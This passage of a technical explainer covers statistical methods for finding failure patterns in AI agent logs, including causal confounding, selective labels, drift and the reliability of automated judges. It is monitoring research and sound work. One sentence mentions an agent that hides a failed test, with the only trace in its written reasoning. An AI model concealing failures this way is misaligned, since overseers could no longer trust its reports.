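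The holdout matters more here than in an ordinary subgroup search. Repantis and colleagues could fix their list of properties before looking at the errors, but nobody can count the sentences a language model might have written, and a Bonferroni correction needs that count. Even so, *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) notes that comparable agent-based approaches return hypotheses based on raw rates or an agent's judgement, with no statistical test.

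*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example for agent logs. It describes a team of language model agents built at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. An orchestrator sends out *scouts*, which typically read 50 to 200 runs and suggest patterns. It then gives the most promising suggestions to *investigators*. Each investigator takes one hypothesis, has a cheaper model extract the relevant feature from the runs, and compares successful runs with failed ones. The report is supposed to include only hypotheses that an investigator has marked as confirmed.

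One finding came from 250 attempts at Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. In 94 of the 112 runs that used Python and got the wrong answer, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics. A subgroup search over tool names and run times could not have found this pattern. But code with the wrong mathematics usually gives a wrong answer, so the attribute "wrong mathematics" partly restates the target. A model may also be more likely to label the mathematics wrong if its input shows that the run failed.

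The procedure doesn't set any runs aside for testing. The three collections used in the main comparison held between 236 and 296 runs, so a scout may already have read a large part of the data that an investigator later uses to test its idea. Shuffling the outcomes and rerunning the procedure would be an alternative, but a report cost $44 on average for two of the collections, so 999 repetitions would cost about $44,000.

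### Did the reports help engineers?

Manglik and colleagues gave 12 professional engineers 90 minutes to improve the software around the language model in an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six engineers received a report from Insights Generator and six received one from a simpler system built on Claude Code, but they didn't know which system had written their report. The researchers then ran each improved agent on 100 new tasks. They later repeated the study with 16 engineers and an agent that did longer professional tasks, such as legal and banking work.

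| Tasks solved | Unmodified agent | Simpler system's report | Insights Generator's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets (6 engineers per group) | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Professional tasks (8 per group) | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

The two groups gained 16.2 and 30.4 percentage points on spreadsheets, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). On the professional tasks, the difference was about two points and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

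Everyone in a group read the same report, so each study compares two particular reports. No group worked without a report, so we can't tell how much of the 30.4 points the engineers would have gained anyway. A separate experiment with a coding agent in place of the engineers suggests it could be a lot. In one trial on the spreadsheet tasks, the agent raised the success rate from about 42% to 80%, both with the source code alone and with the reports added. In a second trial, it reached 88% with the reports and 76% without them.

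The version chosen by a validation test solved 28 of the 144 professional tasks with the reports and 35 without them, while the unmodified agent averaged 31. The researchers emphasise the best version from any round, which solved 42 with the reports, but picking the best of seven rounds after seeing the test results favours versions that scored well by chance.

Twelve experts rated individual findings from the two spreadsheet reports on a five-point scale, and the averages were 4.25 for Insights Generator and 4.22 for the simpler system. The spreadsheet study is fairly good evidence that one report was more useful than the other, but these ratings don't show that its individual findings were truer.

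The cost depends heavily on the length of the runs and the choice of model. With Claude Opus 4.6, a report cost about $17 for the spreadsheet runs and $174 for the professional tasks, or 74 cents a run. With the open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash, reports on the same runs cost $8 and $19, and language model judges preferred them to the Opus versions.

### Forty-eight rounds against statistics

Manglik and colleagues also compared Insights Generator with four cheaper baselines, none of which cost more than 28 cents a report:

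- a ranking of tool calls, error messages and phrases by how much more often they occurred in failed runs;
- a combination of significance tests on 40 to 60 hand-made features, a search for subgroups with many failures, and clustering;
- a language model's report on 20 runs, chosen mostly for containing phrases typical of failure;
- a language model's write-up of the ranking and the combined statistics.

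Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compared the reports in pairs. The baselines lost all 48 rounds against Insights Generator.

The judges had to pick the report that an engineer would find more useful for fixing the agent, so their choices don't show that subgroup discovery finds fewer true patterns. A bare list of conditions and rates can be entirely correct and still give an engineer little help with a repair. Presentation clearly mattered, since the combined statistics won 7% of their rounds against all the reports in the comparison on the spreadsheet runs, but 23% once a language model had written them up together with the ranking. Subgroups were also only one part of the combined baseline, so its losses can't be attributed to them, and no engineer tried to repair an agent with any of the four reports.

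The judges also favored long reports. The researchers used a language model to check up to three of the runs cited for each finding, and removed the findings that those runs didn't support. This cut three of the nine findings from one report. The judges preferred the unfiltered versions in 13 of 16 rounds. A method that reports only findings that pass a strict test would score badly with such judges.

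Still, the result is believable as a measure of usefulness for repairs. Forty to sixty hand-made features can describe only a limited range of patterns, and an engineer can do more with "the code implements the wrong formula" than with "failures are common among runs with more than six tool calls".

### Exact membership or a judgement about meaning

Anyone with the log can recount subgroup S, because it contains exactly the deployments that lasted longer than two hours. Two people who count separately will both find 500 runs and 60 flags, though they may disagree about whether the flags are right.

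| Kind of pattern | What a reader can recount | What depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on logged facts | Members, support and target rate | Whether the flags are right |
| Rule on model-written attributes | The same figures, if the team kept the column | Also whether each run really has the attribute |
| Group from a model's internals | The list of members | What they share, and whether it holds for other records |
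| Hypothesis in a sentence | The runs cited and the size of the comparison group | Whether each run shows the behaviour |

Manglik and colleagues encountered this boundary when they audited their own reports. All 951 runs cited in the spreadsheet and exam reports existed. They could reproduce the figure of 112 in the finding about wrong mathematics exactly from the recorded outcomes, but they describe the figure of 94 as a "semantic judgment" that this check could not verify. Only 62% of the quotations in the spreadsheet reports and 41% of those in the exam reports matched the transcripts word for word.

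Some methods treat subgroup membership as a matter of degree. *GH-ESD* (2025), which looks for errors in image models, scores how strongly each object matches a hypothesis and tests whether errors become more common as the match gets stronger. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it leaves no fixed set of records to count.

A language model's judgement about meaning can also change while the log stays the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and the average score shifted in every pair, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a team labels runs for evasiveness again after a model update, the subgroup may have different members. The team should store the column of labels with the model version and exact instructions, and have people label a sample of runs for the attribute without seeing the flags.

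Sometimes a team can turn the language model's sentence into a rule. "The agent gives up when the server is slow" could become "at least three timeouts AND the run ends within a minute of the last one". Anyone can count the runs that match, and runs on which the rule and the language model disagree are worth reading. This won't work when an agent hides a failed test and leaves no trace of it outside its written reasoning, so a person or a language model has to read the runs to find that pattern.

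## Why a subgroup does not give a cause or a forecast

Even when anyone can recount a rule's members, readers can take the rule to mean more than it does. Someone who sees "deployment task AND longer than two hours: 12% flagged" could read it as any of these claims:

- The 500 long deployments in this log had more flags than other runs.
- Running for more than two hours makes deployments go wrong.
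- Next month's long deployments will have more incidents than other runs.

Subgroup discovery supports only the claim about the log. The claim about causes is about what would happen if the company kept deployments short, which nobody has tried, and the forecast is about runs that haven't happened yet. The forecast could be right even if the claim about causes is wrong, since long deployments may keep getting flags just because the team keeps monitoring them more strictly.

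### One detector with two settings

Suppose the detector has a strict setting and a lenient one, and the company mostly uses the strict one for work on live servers.

| Setting | All runs | Flags | Flag rate | Runs in S | Flags in S | Flag rate in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2,000 | 280 | 14% | 420 | 59 | 14% |
| Lenient | 8,000 | 120 | 1.5% | 80 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Both | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 500 | 60 | 12% |

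Within each setting, the detector flags long deployments about as often as other deployments. At the ordinary rates, 420 strict runs and 80 lenient ones should produce 58.8 + 1.2 = 60 flags, which is the number in S. The 12% flag rate in S comes from the setting, because the strict setting applied to 84% of the runs in S and only 17% of the others.

The setting is a *confounder*, a factor that affects the target and tends to occur with the rule's condition. *Discovering Reliable Causal Rules* (Budhathoki, Boley and Vreeken, 2020) points out that scores such as WRAcc measure how often the target occurs among records that match a rule, not how often it would occur if someone made records match. A confounder can reverse the sign of a difference, which is known as Simpson's paradox.

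The usual remedy is to *stratify*, which means comparing like with like and then averaging. Budhathoki and colleagues define the effect of a rule as

effect = sum over strata of: share of all records × (target rate with the rule − target rate without it)

For S this gives 0.2 × (14.05% − 13.99%) + 0.8 × (1.25% − 1.50%), or about −0.2 percentage points. The unadjusted gap was 8.4 points.

The adjusted figure is unstable because 80% of the weight falls on 80 lenient runs with a single flag. A second flag there would raise the result by one percentage point. Comparing 60 actual flags with 60 expected ones is more stable. Budhathoki and colleagues deal with small strata by subtracting a safety margin that assumes the worst possible variance. In this log, the margin for S would be about 11 points, more than the unadjusted gap. In simulated data with one known true cause, their score recovered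 the right rule more often than WRAcc did, especially from small samples.

### When stratifying is not enough

Reading the adjusted difference as a causal effect requires four conditions, and an agent log can easily violate each of them:

- The target must not affect the attributes. If a flag pauses a run until someone has checked it, flagged runs become long runs.
- The attributes must not affect the variables used for stratifying. If the system switches to the strict setting once a run passes 90 minutes, length really does cause flags, and stratifying by setting would hide that.
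- The attributes must not affect one another. Being a deployment task probably makes a run longer, so S breaks this condition.
- No unrecorded factor may affect the attributes.

Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is not causal if any of its assumptions is violated. When they applied it to the passengers of the *Titanic*, the top rule for survival was being a woman in first or second class. They used no control variables, so reading that rule as a cause depends entirely on their judgement that none were needed.

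The last condition is usually the hardest to check. If nobody logged the agent's version, the team can't stratify by it, but it can work out how strong a hidden cause would have to be. The flag rate in S is 3.4 times the rate elsewhere. To produce that ratio by itself, an unrecorded yes/no factor would have to be at least 3.4 times as common in S as elsewhere and multiply the flag rate by at least 3.4. The detector setting meets both requirements, since it is five times as common in S and multiplies the flag rate by nine. An agent version used for nearly all long deployments and few other runs could meet them too.

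### Changing one factor

The team can avoid much of this guesswork by intervening. To test the effect of the setting, it can rerun the detector on all 10,000 stored transcripts with the strict setting. The difference between S and the other runs should then disappear.

Testing a cause of the agent's behaviour requires running the agent again. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the delivery company Meituan does this for a customer-service agent. After language-model reviewers confirm a failure, the system looks for the cause. It doesn't count a change to the agent's instructions shortly before the failure as proof, because "co-occurrence is not causation". Where feasible, it replays the case and varies the model, the instructions or the tools independently. If it can't isolate a cause, it labels the case "unknown" or lists several causes.

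Agents behave somewhat randomly, so a run that failed once may succeed on replay with nothing changed. The team therefore needs to replay the original version repeatedly for comparison. Replaying one job explains only that case, so a claim about long deployments in general requires many jobs. Assigning a change to jobs at random is the most reliable way to test its effect, because it balances unrecorded causes, on average, between jobs with and without the change.

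A randomised trial also makes it possible to search for subgroups in which a treatment has an unusually large effect. Suppose the company adds a permission check to a random half of its runs. In one group of runs, the incident rate is 10% with or without the check. In another, it is 5% without the check and 1% with it. An ordinary search would rank the first group higher, but the check helps only the second. *Causal Rule Sets for Identifying Subgroups with Enhanced Treatment Effect* (Wang and Rudin, 2017) presents a method that searches for short rules describing such subgroups.

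*Learning Subgroups with Maximum Treatment Effects without Causal Heuristics* (2025) proves that all records in the subgroup with the largest average effect must have the same expected effect. Otherwise, dropping the records with smaller expected effects would raise the average. Random assignment doesn't protect a search for this subgroup from chance findings, so any subgroup it finds needs the same corrections and holdout tests as any other.

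### Reviewers who look where the last search pointed

A subgroup can also influence the data the team collects next. Suppose 1% of runs are incidents everywhere, so S contains five incidents and the rest of the log contains 95. Because S came first on the list, reviewers read all 500 of its runs, along with a random 500 of the others. They confirm five incidents in each set. If the company trains its next detector on these results and treats every unread run as harmless, incidents will seem 19 times as common in S as elsewhere. The new detector will probably flag more long deployments, and the next search will return S again.

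The error comes from including the unread runs. If the training data included only runs that someone had read, the incident rate would be 1% in both groups. Weighting each run by the number of runs it represents, as DSL does, would also correct the error.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a loop of this kind mathematically. In its model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, with probabilities proportional to the crimes recorded so far. Any crime the officer finds is added to that area's count. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually visits only the area with the 11% rate. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting counts and on luck, so the counts never come to reflect that the areas are the same.

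Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where the officer goes. If reports and the officer's own finds have equal weight, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the quieter area 46.4% of visits, close to its 47.6% share of crime. If reports have a weight of 5%, the area's share of visits falls to 29%. Customer complaints could weaken the loop for an incident team in the same way, provided customers complain at the same rate regardless of where reviewers look.

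Ensign and colleagues remove the remaining error by discarding finds more often from areas that police were more likely to visit. In simulations of two areas, based on drug crime in Oakland, the uncorrected model used only police finds and eventually sent every patrol to one area, which should have received 56.7% of them. The corrected model settled near the right share. These results assume that officers find crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might fail otherwise. A detector that raised more false alarms on long transcripts would violate a similar assumption if reviewers tended to accept its verdicts.

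The general name for the problem is *selective labels*, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) with the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. To compare a predictive model with the judges, they relied on some judges being more lenient than others, since lenient judges' records include outcomes for people whom a strict judge would have held. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links the problem to verification bias in medicine, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983 and which arises when only selected patients receive the definitive test.

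Selective labels also make it hard to evaluate a new detector on old records. Suppose it flags 300 past runs, of which reviewers had read 180 and confirmed 36 as incidents. Nobody read the other 120, so the share of its flags that are real incidents could be anywhere from 12% to 52%. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains such bounds using loans. If loan officers refused applicants whom an AI system would have accepted, nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. D'Amour discusses work by Ben-Michael and colleagues showing that a randomised trial of two ways of making the decisions can narrow the bounds, because each reveals some outcomes that the other does not.

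*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives bounds for when the people choosing cases also saw unrecorded information. A single estimate is possible if the choice of cases depended only on recorded information and every kind of case had some chance of being chosen. A team can guarantee both conditions by sending some runs to reviewers at random.

Meituan's system similarly sends the most suspicious conversations for detailed review, along with samples of borderline cases and of conversations with low scores or rare features. Jiang and colleagues write that reviewing only the highest scores "would entrench the screener's historical bias". The results feed back into the screener, except for inconclusive cases and those where the review itself failed. The confirmed failure rate is still the number of confirmed failures divided by the number of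 all conversations, including those that received no detailed review. If the confirmations are right, it is therefore a lower bound on the true failure rate, and more review capacity could raise it without any change in the agent.

### The same rule next month

A confounded rule can still give good forecasts as long as the conditions that produced it stay the same. S will have a flag rate of about 12% next month if the strict setting still covers 84% of long deployments and nothing else changes. Suppose the company instead uses the strict setting for only 180 of next month's 500 long deployments. At each setting's old flag rate, the detector would flag about 30 of the 500, so the flag rate would fall by half to 6% even if the agents behaved as before.

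This is an example of *drift*, a change over time in the data or the relationships within it. A new agent model may make different mistakes, and a new detector may recognise different ones. Users also change what they ask for, perhaps because they have learned to trust the agent with riskier jobs.

Under the formula for uniform errors, a change in the flag rate equals the change in the incident rate multiplied by the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, stress that this holds over time only if both error rates stay the same. They recommend measuring the rates again after any change to the product, the users' traffic, the labelling guidelines, the judge's instructions or the model behind it. At Meta, where they work, a panel of automated judges had been in use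 for more than a year before anyone measured these rates. For failures caused by the agent's own limitations, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate was −0.022, no better than guessing. In later audits it rose to 0.22, 0.33 and 0.55. A chart of flagged failures over that period would have mixed changes in the agent with changes in the judges.

The overall flag rate can hide such a shift. If S loses 30 flags and the rest of the log stays the same, the overall rate falls only from 4% to 3.7%. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that fixes its list of subgroups in advance, compares each subgroup's performance in a reference period and a current period, and divides the difference by the estimated uncertainty of that difference. Applied to flag rates, this gives 3.3 for S and only 1.1 for the whole log, so the change is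 much clearer in S.

Giobergia and colleagues declare drift if any one subgroup crosses the threshold, so a long list of subgroups needs the same kind of correction as a search through many candidates. Their method is meant for cases where the right answers arrive over time. If the target is flags instead, the method can't separate a change in the agents from a change in the detector.

Finding the affected group without a fixed list is harder, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists it as an open problem. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a two-stage test that first checks whether performance has dropped unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup, then looks for an explanation. *Covariate shift* means the mix of records has changed, as when fewer long deployments use the strict setting.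 *Outcome shift* means similar records now have different outcomes, as when the detector flags 7% of strict runs instead of 14%. Either could halve the flag rate in S, but they call for different responses.

### Where two populations differ

An ordinary subgroup search can miss a change in a group's flag rate after an update. Suppose the detector flagged 2% of a group's runs before the update and 6% afterwards, and the group has equally many runs from each period. Its overall flag rate is 4%, the same as for the whole log, so its WRAcc is zero.

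*Differential Subgroup Discovery*, published by Xu and Vreeken in April 2026, searches for groups of this kind. It looks for a rule under which similar members of two populations have different outcomes. Their program, DiffSub, maximises

G × E − λ × C

where G rewards rules that cover a large part of both populations, E measures how far apart the two target distributions are among records that match the rule, and C measures how much the target still depends on the other attributes within each population. The user chooses λ, the weight of that penalty. E does not compare the gap with the one outside the group, so if two populations differ equally everywhere, the best rule may simply cover the whole table.

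DiffSub compared deaths among men and women in hospital data from the COVID-19 pandemic. It found a group of patients with diabetes who were not Black and had neither hypertension nor cerebrovascular disease. Men in this group died substantially more often than women, but the group's overall death rate was not high, so an ordinary subgroup search would not have found it. Another test compared two models that predict whether someone has a high income. Among people without a PhD and with capital gains above about $2,600, logistic regression was wrong 20% of the time and gradient boosting 3%. An incident team could compare two detectors in the same way if it had the right labels.

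DiffSub also recovered the groups that Xu and Vreeken planted in simulated data more accurately than the other methods did. On a partly simulated benchmark with known treatment effects, its error was 1.73, compared with 2.17 and 2.33 for two methods based on decision trees. An opaque method had a lower error of 1.19. Removing the penalty C raised DiffSub's error to 3.77.

When membership isn't random, Xu and Vreeken need three assumptions to read the gap as the effect of belonging to one population rather than the other. First, every kind of record must be possible in both populations. If only the new agent version handles database work, no comparison can show how the update changed that work. Second, the recorded attributes must account for every common cause of membership and outcome. Third, C must be zero, which means that within the group the other attributes make no further difference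 to the outcome in either population.

If C is zero, the team no longer needs to stratify within the group. But DiffSub penalises C without forcing it to zero, and for numeric targets it checks averages instead of whole distributions. Random assignment removes the need for C to be zero, but an update rolled out to everyone on one day is not randomly assigned, and users may have started asking for different work that same week. Xu and Vreeken advise treating the results as hypotheses that need outside confirmation.

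### From a rule to a test

An incident team with a promising subgroup can proceed in five steps:

1. **Write the rule down.** Record the exact conditions, the target, the detector's version and setting, and the smallest difference worth acting on. Do this before looking at any new data.
2. **Check it on later data.** Use runs from a later month and count each job once. If the difference has gone, look for a change in the agent, the detector or the users' requests before blaming chance.
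3. **Stratify.** Compare actual with expected flags within each detector setting, agent version and team, but leave out factors that the rule's own conditions bring about. S would drop out here, with 60 flags against 60 expected. For a group that survives, people should label a random sample from each stratum to see whether the incident rate is high too.
4. **Change one factor.** Choose half of the new jobs at random, apply the change to them, and keep everything else the same.
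5. **Measure again.** Reviewers label a random sample from both halves, including runs without flags, and don't know which jobs had the change.

Suppose a group of long deployments has passed the first three steps, and the company gives 500 of its next 1,000 such jobs a two-hour limit. Reviewers check all 1,000 and find 10 incidents among the jobs with the limit and 25 among the others. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so the limit probably prevents incidents. It may do so for a reason the team didn't expect, such as the agent starting again with a shorter transcript. Reviewers also have to follow each job to its end, because an agent stopped after two hours may finish the work in a second run and cause the incident then.
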